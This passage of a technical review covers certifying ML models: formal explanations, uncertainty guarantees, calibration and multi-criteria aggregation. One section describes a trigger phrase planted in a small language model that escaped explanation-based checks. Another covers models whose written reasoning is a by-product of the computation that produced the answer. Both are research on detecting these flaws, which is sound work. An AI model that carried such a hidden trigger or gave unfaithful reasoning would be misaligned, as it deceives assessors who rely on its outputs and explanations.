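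| Images and network | Range | Definition | Pixels not free | With a counterexample | Undecided | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 layers | 0.25 | Standard | 248 | 0 | 248 | 45 |
| Digits, 3 layers | 0.25 | New | 255 | 160 | 94 | 10 |
| Digits, 7 layers | 0.25 | Standard | 452 | 0 | 452 | 239 |
| Digits, 7 layers | 0.25 | New | 457 | 207 | 249 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 layers | 8 steps | Standard | 461 | 0 | 461 | 150 |
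| CIFAR-10, 3 layers | 8 steps | New | 462 | 210 | 252 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 16 steps | Standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 425 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 16 steps | New | 733 | 467 | 266 | 109 |

The pixels that are not free still form a sufficient set, so the guarantee still holds. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban regard the pixels with a counterexample as the most important, but that ranking depends partly on the verifier's failures. They illustrate the two definitions with a tumour classifier that uses nine measurements. Under the standard definition, the verifier proved that the eighth measurement could be free. Under the new one, the undecided seventh measurement could also vary, and the verifier found a counterexample for the eighth, which was therefore classed as decisive.

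### What adversarial training does to explanation size

In the VeriX+ experiments, Wu and colleagues compared an ordinary digit classifier with an adversarially trained one at a range of 5 per cent. Among correctly classified digits, 4 per cent were already robust for the first network and 52 per cent for the second, so more than half of the second network's correct predictions had no informative explanation. For the rest, the average explanation was 177 pixels for the first network and 128 for the second. The adversarially trained network was about one percentage point less accurate.

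Wu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training teaches a network which pixels carry the key information. A larger margin could also produce smaller explanations, without any change in what the network relies on. Changing the linear score to 3a + 2b + c − 0.5 would keep the same weights but raise the score at (1, 1, 1) to 5.5. With r = 1.5, fixing a would then be enough, whereas the original score needed two fixed features. The two averages also come from different images, because each leaves out the digits on which that network was already robust.

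Doubtful predictions tend to have larger explanations, as one would expect if explanation size partly measures the margin. The ordinary network's wrong predictions needed 399 fixed pixels on average, more than twice as many as its correct ones. Wu and colleagues also gave a digit classifier photographs and traffic signs, which it had never seen in training. A random photograph would have a larger explanation than a random digit about 93 per cent of the time, and a random traffic sign would about 98 per cent of the time.

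### Whether a sufficient set explains anything to a person

Researchers in this field judge explanations mainly by size and computing time. Bassan and colleagues call it a common assumption that smaller explanations are more meaningful, and Wu and colleagues leave the question of how useful VeriX+ explanations are to people for future work. There are good reasons to doubt the assumption. An explanation of 450 pixels covers more than half of a digit image, and De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban call one such set "too large to be meaningful". Even a small set can mislead. Someone who sees only the explanation {b, c} in the linear example may conclude that a is unimportant, although a has the largest weight and is a sufficient explanation by itself. The free features, which papers often call "irrelevant", are irrelevant only while the others stay fixed. A list of pixels, however short, also does not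 describe how the network combines them.

Defenders of formal explanations can reply that the alternatives are often false. Anchors, a popular method, also looks for a sufficient set of features but tests it only on samples. When Bassan and colleagues checked its explanations with a verifier, only 25 per cent were sufficient on digits, 17 per cent on traffic signs and 3 per cent on CIFAR-10. In the VeriX paper, Wu and colleagues kept the part of a "keep right" sign that Anchors had selected and replaced the background, and the network classified the new image as a "yield" sign with 99.92 per cent confidence. An accident investigator who relied on that explanation would have wrongly ruled out the background.

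The counterexamples may help people more than the sets do. VeriX explanations of digits include many black background pixels, which look like noise until one sees the effect of turning them white. For a handwritten 2, white pixels along the left side could turn it into a 0, so the network's prediction depends on those pixels being black. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban likewise find that the pixels with counterexamples show a recognisable change from one digit to another, while the full explanation does not. These are the researchers' own readings of a few pictures, and a counterexample that changes hundreds of pixels slightly may be much harder to interpret.

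Much of the difficulty comes from using pixels as features. A doctor can easily read a sufficient set of three named measurements from a tumour sample and compare it with medical knowledge. Wu and colleagues suggest including skin tone among the features of a model that diagnoses skin disease. If skin tone appears in a minimal explanation, changing it together with features outside the explanation can change the diagnosis, which may reveal bias. If it doesn't appear, the diagnosis can't depend on skin tone while the listed features stay fixed, but another minimal explanation of the same diagnosis may include it.

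The test closest to the runway problem used a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, from a wing camera image reduced to 27 by 54 grey pixels. At a range of 5 per cent, VeriX mostly selected pixels along the painted lines. It also selected an empty area at the bottom of some images, which Wu and colleagues interpret as the network using that area to confirm that the centreline is not there. The proof shows that the selected pixels are enough to keep the estimate within the tolerance, but the interpretation is a guess that needs its own test. Explanations that take minutes or hours are no use to a pilot during the approach, although an investigator could wait for them.

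## Uncertainty guarantees and explanations

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that good accuracy, calibration and coverage do not guarantee that a model decides for sound reasons. An assessor therefore cannot use these three results in place of explanations, even though a held-out test set yields all three in one run and formal explanations can take hours to compute.

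### Two models that held-out data cannot tell apart

A theorem published in August 2026 covers every quantity computable from the certification data, meaning the inputs, their true labels and the model's outputs. These quantities include accuracy, calibration error, the Brier score and conformal coverage.

Suppose a classifier reports a runway when its score is positive. It receives two image measurements, a and b, and a reading v from an infrared sensor. The sensor stayed off while the manufacturer collected the certification data, so v is always 0 there. Compare two models:

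f: score = 3a + 4b

f′: score = 3a + 4b + 12v

1. On the certification data, 12v is always 0, so the models give every input the same score. Accuracy, calibration and coverage therefore agree exactly, and so does any other statistic of this data. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.
2. The explanations differ. As an explanation, Shakhovska and colleagues use the average absolute slope of the score with respect to each input, which is (3, 4, 0) for f and (3, 4, 12) for f′. They compare the two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, here (9 + 16)/(5 × 13), or about 0.38. A larger weight on v brings it as close to 0 as one likes.
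3. In service, somebody turns the sensor on. At a = b = −1 and v = 1, f gives −7 and f′ gives 5, so f′ reports a runway that isn't there. If this happens often enough, the accuracy of f′ falls below that of f by any chosen margin up to one half.

Shakhovska and colleagues call the cosine "fidelity", with the sound model as the reference. This differs from faithfulness, since the list (3, 4, 12) describes f′ perfectly. The problem is that f′ relies on an input it should ignore. An assessor who receives only f′ has no sound model for comparison and must judge from the list alone whether a large weight on an idle sensor is acceptable.

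As a numerical check, Shakhovska and colleagues trained a classifier on synthetic data, then made a copy with a weight of 8 on an extra input that was always 0. Both models had 88.2 per cent coverage, 82.4 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.020, but the copy's fidelity was only 0.19, and its accuracy fell to 40.9 per cent once the extra input became active.

A second theorem covers the less extreme case in which the input varies slightly. If v has standard deviation ε in the certification data, the results of the checks on predictions can differ between the two models, but the difference shrinks to zero as ε does. In simulations, coverage differed by less than half a percentage point for ε up to 0.1, while the gap in fidelity stayed near 0.4. The theorem also applies to rare cues, because a cue that is present (v = 1) in one input out of 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01.

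More data can help in this case, because the two models no longer agree exactly. But the assessor would need about 14,000 labelled examples to estimate a coverage of 90 per cent to within half a percentage point, and would also need to know the sound model's coverage.

### Does a robustness proof belong among the checks that fail?

Certified robustness does not meet Shakhovska and colleagues' own definition of a guarantee that cannot detect the flaw, although they include it as one. A robustness proof covers every input in a ball, including inputs that never occur in the data, so the certification data do not determine its result.

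In the example, both models have a score of 7 at a = b = 1 and v = 0. If each input can change by up to 0.5, the score of f can fall by at most 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, so f is provably robust. The score of f′ can fall by 0.5 × 19 = 9.5, to below zero, so f′ is not robust. A verifier therefore distinguishes two models that agree on all the data. Randomised smoothing can too, because it adds noise to v as well as to the other inputs.

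This works only if the ball reaches the part of the input space where the models differ. If we replace 12v with 12 · relu(2v − 1), the term stays at 0 until v exceeds one half and reaches 12 at v = 1. With a radius of 0.4, the proof now succeeds for both models, although f′ still fails when the sensor comes on. A specification that lets the image change but not the sensor reading would miss the flaw at any radius.

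An explanation check that measures slopes only at the certification inputs also fails to detect the same replacement, because the slope with respect to v is 0 at all of them. The proof by Shakhovska and colleagues avoids this problem by averaging slopes over a reference distribution in which every input varies. This makes their comparison uneven, because the explanation check is allowed to use inputs from outside the data and the prediction checks are not.

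The theorem rules out certification from held-out data alone. Their practical conclusion goes further, claiming that detecting the flaw requires access to the model's internal structure, so nobody can certify against it when a vendor offers only an interface that returns outputs. But a single query with v = 1 separates f from f′, and anyone who can query the model's score at two nearby inputs can estimate a slope. Internal access becomes valuable when the assessor doesn't know which input to try. A weight of 12 is easy to notice in a linear model, but guessing a hidden phrase that triggers a language model is nearly hopeless.

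Even internal access may not be enough, as another of their experiments shows. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, to predict which messages on the Telegram network people forward most, and planted a trigger phrase in some of the training messages. As they planted it more often, the share of messages that the phrase could push into the wrong class rose from 39 to 100 per cent, while coverage on clean messages stayed between 88 and 90 per cent. They also computed integrated gradients, which use the model's internals, but only for clean messages. The gradients did not reveal the trigger because none of those messages contained it.

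### How much the theorem adds

Researchers already knew that a model's results on test data do not determine how it behaves on other data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats this as true by definition, since training minimises errors only on data from one distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed how much this matters in practice in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. In applications from medical imaging to language processing, the models did equally well on held-out data but behaved differently on stress tests. One kind of stress test changes something in the input that should make no difference, such as turning on the idle sensor, and checks whether the output changes.

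Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a result closer to the new theorem. When the data fill only a small part of the input space, any classifier has a counterpart that gives the same outputs on all the data but has almost any gradient explanation one chooses. They concluded that a reassuring explanation does not prove a model is sound, which is nearly the opposite of Shakhovska and colleagues' conclusion that assessors need explanations because predictions reveal too little. Both conclusions rest on the fact that data do not determine a model's slope in directions in which the data never vary.

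The 2026 theorem shows that an assessor cannot detect hidden flaws of this type with another held-out statistic or a new combination of existing ones, because any such test flags the sound model as often as the flawed one. The theorem does not show that explanations would solve the problem.

Some popular explanation methods have a similar limitation, according to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output on a given input and its output on a baseline, and which treat features separately when the model does. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among its contributors. For flexible models such as neural networks, using these scores to predict whether raising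 a feature would raise the output can be no better than random guessing.

Two models with a single input show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. The first model computes x. The second computes 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the feature's score has to be 1 for both. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 increases the first model's output to 1.1 and lowers the second's to 0.9. Running each model once more reveals this difference, which the scores do not. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing models this way, by defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times on suitably changed inputs.

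### The competence envelope

Shakhovska and colleagues combine the two kinds of check in what they call the competence envelope, the set of operating conditions under which both the predictions and the explanations remain acceptable. Conditions can worsen in four ways: the data drift away from those used in training, training data are scarce, somebody contaminates the data, or computing resources shrink. If C(ω) is the coverage and F(ω) the fidelity under conditions ω, the envelope is

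K = {ω : C(ω) ≥ 1 − α and F(ω) ≥ 1 − β}.

If both quantities only fall as conditions worsen, a model leaves the envelope as soon as either drops below its limit.

The envelope was mapped using 30,066 messages from Telegram channels that report on war. A linear classifier predicted from the text whether a message had been forwarded a lot or a little. All the models were trained on messages from January 2026. The conformal sets had a target coverage of 90 per cent, and the coverage check required at least 88 per cent. The explanation check required a profile drift, 1 − F, of at most 0.20 from the profile of a model with ample training data. Accuracy and coverage in the table are percentages.

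| Test month | Training messages | Accuracy | Coverage | Profile drift | Failed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,000 | 86.7 | 95.3 | 0.13 | None |
| January | 300 | 72.4 | 90.6 | 0.33 | Explanation |
| March | 2,400 | 71.7 | 87.2 | 0.18 | Coverage |
| May | 4,000 | 66.3 | 81.0 | 0.13 | Coverage |
| May | 300 | 61.0 | 84.3 | 0.33 | Both |

Coverage failed first when the data drifted, and the explanation check failed first when training data were scarce. Shakhovska and colleagues found the same pattern in Reddit posts about climate, and also when they replaced the linear classifier with neural networks and tree-based models.

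To test compression, they deleted the classifier's smallest weights and ran it on March messages. With 70 per cent of the weights deleted, profile drift was 0.26, which failed the check, and coverage was 88 per cent, which just passed. Coverage failed only when they deleted 85 per cent. But the model was trained on 2,400 messages, and the table shows 87.2 per cent coverage on March messages for that training size before any deletion. Small differences between runs therefore determine which check fails first under compression.

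The main pattern also partly reflects how they defined the checks. The profile comes from the trained weights, which stay the same when the model is applied to later messages, so profile drift is identical in every month. Scarce training data could hardly lower coverage in January, because conformal sets grow when a model is poor. It did lower accuracy that month, by 14 points. An assessor who looked at accuracy as well as coverage would have noticed the problem without any explanation.

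A fairer test is whether the explanation measure improves a forecast of the model's errors. On the Telegram data, the prediction measures alone accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in error across conditions, and adding the explanation measure raised this to only 76 per cent. The gain was larger on Reddit, from 57 to 67 per cent.

Explanations should help most when training data is contaminated. In another experiment, Shakhovska and colleagues planted a rare cue in the Telegram training messages of one class, so that the cue alone could change the classifier's answer. In the strongest attack, the share of messages misclassified because of the cue rose from 28 to 88 per cent, while coverage stayed at 90 per cent. Profile drift rose from 0.10 to 0.18, which they present as evidence that the explanation tracks the attack. But 0.18 is below the limit of 0.20, so the compromised classifier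 would have passed both checks. Even in the weakest attack, the cue caused the classifier to misclassify 66 per cent of messages, and profile drift barely changed.

### Reasoning that a language model writes down

Language models can produce their own explanations. Many write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The chain is faithful if the answer results from the computation it describes. To test this, researchers often edit or delete part of the chain and see whether the answer changes.

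*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, October 2026) proves a limit on detectors of faithful reasoning that see only how a model responds to a fixed set of edits. If a model with faithful reasoning and a model whose reasoning is a mere by-product respond identically to every edit, the detector must give both the same score. The proof takes one line, because the score is a function of the responses.

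Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24. It writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. If a tester changes 68 to 78, a model that uses its written steps answers 418. Another model may compute 408 internally before it writes the steps, but follow the text whenever the two disagree. It also answers 418 after the edit, although the written steps played no part in its original answer.

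As with the idle sensor, the limit applies only to a given body of evidence. Mohammad and colleagues point out that a richer set of edits, or the model's internal states, might separate the two cases. They built a detector, also called SIFT, that uses internal states, and compared it with existing detectors on 14,996 chains from eight model families. On the standard measure for such detectors, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Existing detectors' scores fell by at least 0.15 on a new subject, model or language, and one fell from 0.77 to 0.48 across languages.

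More than 80 per cent of the inconsistency in verdicts came from random variation between runs, not from changes to the chains. SIFT was more consistent than any single run of another detector, but four combined runs of a simpler detector were nearly as consistent. SIFT also gave no verdict on 51 per cent of the chains. Internal access can remove the theoretical obstacle, but it brought little practical advantage in these experiments.

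### Better calibration can improve explanations

Explanations and uncertainty estimates can also support each other. Many explanation methods remove features, for example by blanking out parts of an image, and record how the model's probabilities change. If the model is badly calibrated on blanked images, those changes can mislead. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, made this precise for explanations of a model's overall behaviour. They define the value of a set of features as the reduction in the average loss when the model sees those features instead of none. For the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, they prove that

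value = baseline bias + information about the label − calibration error.

The baseline bias is zero if the model's answer with every feature removed matches how common each label is.

Suppose two labels are equally common, and a model with no features gives each a probability of 50 per cent. Its average log loss is 0.69. An explanation values each feature by how much the loss falls when the model uses that feature alone. With only feature A, the model is right 80 per cent of the time, but its confidence is always 99 per cent. Its loss is 0.93, so A has a value of −0.24 and seems to do harm. With only feature B, the model is right 70 per cent of the time and its confidence is 70 per cent. Its loss is 0.61, so B has a value of 0.08. The explanation ranks B above A, although A is more informative about the label. If the model's confidence with A were 80 per cent, the value of A would be 0.19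 and the ranking would be correct.

Ordinary temperature scaling uses complete inputs to set one temperature, which may not suit inputs with missing features. Decker and colleagues therefore developed ReCalX, which sets a separate temperature for each level of feature removal. The table gives the largest calibration error at any level of removal for four ImageNet classifiers when black pixels replace the removed ones. It uses the calibration error in the formula, so the figures are not comparable with expected calibration errors.

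| Classifier | Original | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Ordinary scaling made the ViT worse. So a model can pass a calibration check on complete images and still give unreliable probabilities for the altered images used to produce its explanations. An assessor who receives such explanations should ask for calibration at each level of removal.

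Recalibration also improved the explanations. On a dataset of electricity prices, Decker and colleagues removed the three features that the explanation ranked highest and retrained the model. Its loss rose by 33 per cent with the recalibrated ranking and by 24 per cent with the original one, so the recalibrated ranking had identified more useful features. On ImageNet, recalibration made the explanations more stable on average for every classifier and explanation method tested. Decker, Tresp and Buettner had reported in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) that recalibrated explanations agree better with what people consider important in an image. For the DenseNet and Shapley values, the rank correlation with human attention rose from 0.16 to 0.24.

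None of these tests measures faithfulness directly. Retraining shows which features are useful to a new model, which may differ from those the original model used. Agreement with people can even be a bad sign, because if a network recognises runways by the surrounding grass, a faithful explanation should highlight the grass. Recalibration also changes the probabilities being explained. If the deployed system acts on the original probabilities, the original explanation may describe it more accurately, even if it looks odd.

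The theory is weaker for explanations of single predictions. Decker and colleagues bound the mean squared difference between an explanation and the one a perfectly calibrated model would have. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound is twice the largest calibration error plus about 4.9. But Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the mean squared difference cannot exceed 4. The bound therefore holds however bad the calibration is, and only the experiments support recalibrating before explaining single predictions.

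### Recalibrating a model that didn't need it

Recalibration can also do harm. In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, Cavus (2026) used an automated tool to train up to 20 models on each of nine credit datasets, and kept those that ranked applicants almost as well as the best. Cavus then recalibrated every model in three ways and measured how often the others disagreed with the best model about the same applicant.

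In five datasets the original models were noticeably miscalibrated, and recalibration improved both calibration and agreement. Average disagreement about people in the smaller class fell from 13.8 per cent to between 8.4 and 9.8 per cent, depending on the recalibration method. In two datasets, with 1,000 and 1,319 records, the models were already well calibrated, and recalibration increased both the calibration error and the disagreement. Cavus calls this the over-calibration paradox.

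The likely cause is that only 200 and 264 records were available for recalibration. Suppose a method sorts 200 applicants into ten groups of 20 by predicted risk and replaces each prediction with the observed default rate in its group. If the true default rate in one group is 45 per cent, there is about a one in four chance that more than half of its members default, and the method would then move the whole group across a 50 per cent threshold. Another model sorts the applicants differently and may leave some of the same people on the other side. Isotonic regression, one of the methods in the study, fits a rising step function to the data and is prone to this error. Temperature scaling avoids it because it never moves a prediction across the 50 per cent threshold.

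Two small datasets are weak evidence for a general rule, and Cavus has no theory of how many records are enough. The study also measured decisions, not explanations. But when equally good models would treat a borderline applicant differently, the reasons the applicant receives can also depend on which model the lender chose. Cavus adds that a lender could exploit these differences by trying several defensible recalibrations and keeping the one that gives the preferred decision, while the overall figures still pass an audit.

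ReCalX also started from only 200 validation images, apparently without this problem. It fits a single number for each level of removal, using 2,000 altered copies of those images, so it is much less able to fit noise than a staircase is. A developer with few held-out cases can reduce the risk by choosing a method with one or two adjustable numbers, and by checking on separate data whether the original model needs recalibrating.

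## Combining several results into one verdict

Suppose a manufacturer submits four results for a runway detector: a robustness certificate, a coverage figure, a stability measurement for its explanations, and the outcome of a test campaign. To approve or refuse the detector, the authority needs to know how likely all four results are to hold at once. It also has to decide whether a strong result on one property can make up for a weak one on another, which depends on the failures people are willing to accept.

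### What separate guarantees imply jointly

If four guarantees each hold with probability 95 per cent, each fails with probability 5 per cent. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of these, 20 per cent, so all four hold together with probability at least 80 per cent. The exact figure is 80 per cent if no two guarantees ever fail together, about 81 per cent if they fail independently, and 95 per cent if they always fail together.

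The manufacturer can reach 95 per cent jointly by limiting each of the four failure probabilities to 1.25 per cent, so that each guarantee holds with probability 98.75 per cent. Each guarantee then needs more testing. Supporting an error rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free test cases at 95 per cent confidence and about 4,400 at 98.75 per cent. The number of cases per guarantee grows slowly as guarantees are added. With 100 guarantees instead of four, each would need about 7,600 cases.

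Assuming the four guarantees are independent hardly helps, since each would still need 98.73 per cent. *Certified Domain Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (2026) limits how much material from the wrong subject area a document search returns. It divides its permitted error equally among many statements. On one dataset, assuming independence moved the certified bound only from 0.709 to 0.693.

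The permitted error need not be divided equally. A formal proof uses none of it, and a randomised smoothing certificate can reach very high confidence just by using more computing time. If a manufacturer has one proof and one smoothing certificate with an error probability of 0.1 per cent, 4.9 per cent remains for the two guarantees that need labelled flight data. If these share it equally, each has to hold with probability 97.55 per cent instead of 98.75 per cent.

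The same arithmetic applies to shares of inputs. Suppose a verifier certifies 600 of 1,000 test frames as robust, and the conformal set contains the true answer for 900. Both properties hold for 500 frames if the 100 uncovered frames are all certified, and for 600 if none of them are. In general, for shares a and b, the share with both properties lies between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. Adding properties widens the range quickly. Four properties that each hold for 80 per cent of inputs could hold together for anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent.

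If the manufacturer checked both properties on the same frames, an assessor can count the frames that passed both instead of relying on this range.

### The same model, data and conditions

These bounds assume that all the results come from the same model. Of the four runway networks in the earlier example, A scored 97 per cent on ordinary frames and D scored 72 per cent under attack. It would be wrong to report both figures as the results of one network, because none of the four achieved both. This mistake is easy to make when separate teams test successive versions of a model, and small changes between versions can matter. In experiments by Duddu and colleagues, pruning alone made a network much less robust.

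The results also have to come from matching data. Suppose the 60 per cent certified robustness comes from clear-weather frames and the 90 per cent coverage from all weathers. If half the frames in service are hazy and nobody has tried to certify them, only 30 per cent of frames in service are certified. The guaranteed overlap then falls from 50 to 20 per cent.

Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues (2024) insist in *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* that developers define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, before assessing anything. They write that many prototypes have no such definition, or only a vague one that equates the domain with whatever the training data covered.

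### When the model has to pass every test

The manufacturer doesn't have to divide the permitted error among the properties if the authority fixes a limit for each one in advance and the model must meet them all. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) uses a p-value for each requirement, which bounds the probability that a model violating the requirement would produce a result at least as good as the one observed. The p-value for the whole set is the largest of these.

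Suppose the four p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The combined value is the largest of the four, 0.04, so the model passes at the 5 per cent level. If the manufacturer had divided the 5 per cent error equally among the tests, each p-value would have had to be below 0.0125, and three of the four tests would have failed. Testing each requirement at the full 5 per cent is safe because a model that violates one of them, such as the coverage requirement, can pass overall only if the test for that requirement gives the wrong answer, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. The manufacturer still needs to divide the error if it publishes four bounds calculated from the data and wants all four to be true.

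Requiring a model to pass every test makes a good model more likely to be rejected. If a good model has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of four tests, its chance of passing all four may be as low as 60 per cent.

Error also accumulates when a manufacturer tests many versions and submits one that passes. If 20 unacceptable versions each have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues deal with this in three steps.

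1. Divide the held-out data into two parts.
2. On one part, find the versions on the Pareto front and put them in order, starting with the one most likely to pass.
3. On the other part, test them in that order, each at the full 5 per cent level, and stop at the first failure.

An unacceptable version can be approved only if the first such version in the order passes by chance, so the overall error stays at 5 per cent however long the list is. If the first version fails, the method approves nothing. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used it to speed up language models by skipping some computation while limiting the loss of accuracy, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) applies it to locating several sound sources. Neither study tests the four properties considered here, but the same statistics would apply to any property measurable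 as an average loss.

Sometimes one setting controls several risks. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) notes that if raising the setting never increases any of the risks, one can choose a value for each risk separately, and the largest of these values will satisfy every limit. If the landing system needs a band of 12 metres to cover the runway threshold often enough and 15 metres to cover its corners, a 15-metre band is enough for both. This approach fails when raising the setting reduces one risk but increases another. For example, adding more noise in randomised smoothing can enlarge the certified radius but lower accuracy.

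*MultiRisk* (2025) sets a sequence of thresholds for several risks and proves lower bounds on the resulting risks, which limit how overcautious the thresholds can be. For systems that may decline to answer, *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) certifies both the error rate on accepted cases and the share of cases accepted, since a system could otherwise achieve a low error rate by answering almost nothing.

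### The Confiance.ai method

An authority can use all-must-pass rules to check whether a model meets its limits, but not to rank models. For an overall assessment, the French research programme Confiance.ai used multi-criteria decision aiding, a set of methods for comparing options that are good in different ways. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) sets out four steps.

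1. Build a tree of attributes. The root is overall trustworthiness, the branches are broad attributes, and the leaves are specific ones that somebody can assess.
2. Choose a measure for each leaf, such as accuracy on images with a given amount of blur.
3. Convert every measure to a common scale from 0 (the property is absent) to 1 (the requirement is completely satisfied).
4. Combine the converted scores with an aggregation rule, and repeat up the tree.

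In symbols, if x₁ to xₙ are the measurements and u₁ to uₙ the conversions, the overall score is

F(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ)).

The combining function F must equal 0 when every score is 0 and 1 when every score is 1, and it must never fall when a score rises. Many rules satisfy these conditions, including the average and the minimum.

The steps before aggregation already involve judgement. Mattioli and colleagues could have placed explainability under ethics or under interaction with users, and they describe their choice as arbitrary. The choice matters if each branch has a fixed weight, because an attribute counts for less on a branch with many others. To convert measurements into scores, they recommend MACBETH, which builds a scale from people's judgements of how much better one level is than another. An error of 10 metres in runway position might score 0.8 and one of 20 metres 0.1, if pilots consider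 the difference between them critical.

### Average, minimum and rules in between

Suppose one model scores 0.9 for robustness and 0.2 for calibration, and another scores 0.6 and 0.5. Both are on the Pareto front, since each is better on one criterion. The table shows their overall scores under several rules.

| Rule | Model with (0.9, 0.2) | Model with (0.6, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.55 | 0.55 |
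| Weighted sum, 0.6 for robustness and 0.4 for calibration | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Weighted sum, 0.4 for robustness and 0.6 for calibration | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Choquet integral, 0.3 for each criterion alone | 0.41 | 0.53 |

A weighted sum treats the criteria as independent, so a gain of 0.1 in robustness adds the same amount to the total whether calibration is excellent or useless. Taking the minimum counts only the weakest score, so improving any other score leaves the combined score unchanged.

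The Choquet integral gives a weight to each criterion and to every group of criteria. With two criteria, it takes the lower score and adds the gap between the two scores, multiplied by the weight of the higher-scoring criterion. The first model gets 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.41 and the second gets 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.53. The rule favours balanced models because the separate weights add up to only 0.6, while the pair has a weight of 1. Raising both separate weights to 0.5 gives the average, and lowering them to 0 gives the minimum.

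The Choquet integral can also prevent double counting. Suppose an assessor adds a third criterion and now scores robustness under attack, certified robustness and calibration. A model that scores 1, 1 and 0 averages 0.67, although the two robustness scores largely measure the same thing. If the assessor gives the two robustness criteria a combined weight of 0.5, the same weight each has alone, the Choquet integral is 0.5.

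A flexible rule such as the Choquet integral needs a weight for every group of criteria except the empty one and the full one, so someone has to supply 14 weights for four criteria and 62 for six. Few people could say with confidence how much calibration, stability and certified robustness are worth together when faithfulness is missing. Mattioli and colleagues recommended such rules because criteria often interact, but described the aggregation step as still in progress.

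The programme later turned to tropical algebra, as Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) report in *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI*. Tropical algebra replaces addition with taking the smaller of two numbers (or, in another version, the larger), and replaces multiplication with addition. The counterpart of a weighted sum is then

min(w₁ + s₁, w₂ + s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores. This is the minimum with an allowance for each criterion. If calibration gets an allowance of 0.1 and robustness none, the two models score 0.3 and 0.6. An assessor can thus be more lenient about one property without letting strength in another pay for it.

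By November 2025, some of the same researchers had moved further away from combining results into a single number. *Introducing RUM* (Gonzalez, Cantat and Pasini, 2025) presents a framework for engineering trustworthy AI components. It proposes a set of trust measures and describes many of them as "of non-aggregative nature".

### A weighted score for weld inspection

Confiance.ai has used a weighted sum in practice, in a competition to inspect car welds for Renault. The system classifies each image of a weld as sound, defective or unknown, and an operator looks at the unknown ones. According to the *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, the final score is

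The results can be combined into one score with a weighted sum: 0.30 · performance + 0.15 · uncertainty + 0.25 · robustness + 0.20 · detection of unusable images + 0.05 · generalisation + 0.05 · drift.

Generalisation means performance on types of weld absent from training, and drift means gradual change in the images. Explanations and formal verification do not count towards the verdict. Performance and uncertainty share one set of test images, and each of the other attributes has its own. The robustness images, for instance, have added blur, changed brightness, rotations of up to 30 degrees or shifts of up to 20 pixels. Using separate images for separate attributes makes sense, but the results then cannot show how many welds the system handles well on every attribute.

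A system with no robustness and perfect scores elsewhere would get 0.75, while one with 0.7 on everything would get 0.70. The formula also rewards some harmful trades. Raising the detection score from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.08, and letting the uncertainty score fall from 0.9 to 0.5 subtracts only 0.06, so a competitor who can trade one for the other gains 0.02.

The task description, *Renault Welding inspection*, states that defective welds classified as sound "shall imperatively be minimized". The protocol implements this by assigning a cost of 3,000 to each missed defect and 30 to each false alarm, so avoiding 100 false alarms still offsets one missed defect. Before rescaling, the cost term within the performance score contributes at most 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the total, although missed defects also lower other terms. If the factory could not tolerate missed defects above a certain rate, it would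 need a separate limit on that rate.

To guard against competitors exploiting the formula, the organisers checked that always answering "sound" or always answering "defective" earns a very low score, and that always answering "unknown" earns about 10 out of 100. For the same reason, they replaced precision with F1 as the main measure of performance. Precision is the share of positive answers that are correct, so if defective welds are the positive class, a system that reports only the most obvious of a hundred defects has perfect precision. F1 also accounts for missed defects, so this system's F1 is about 0.02.

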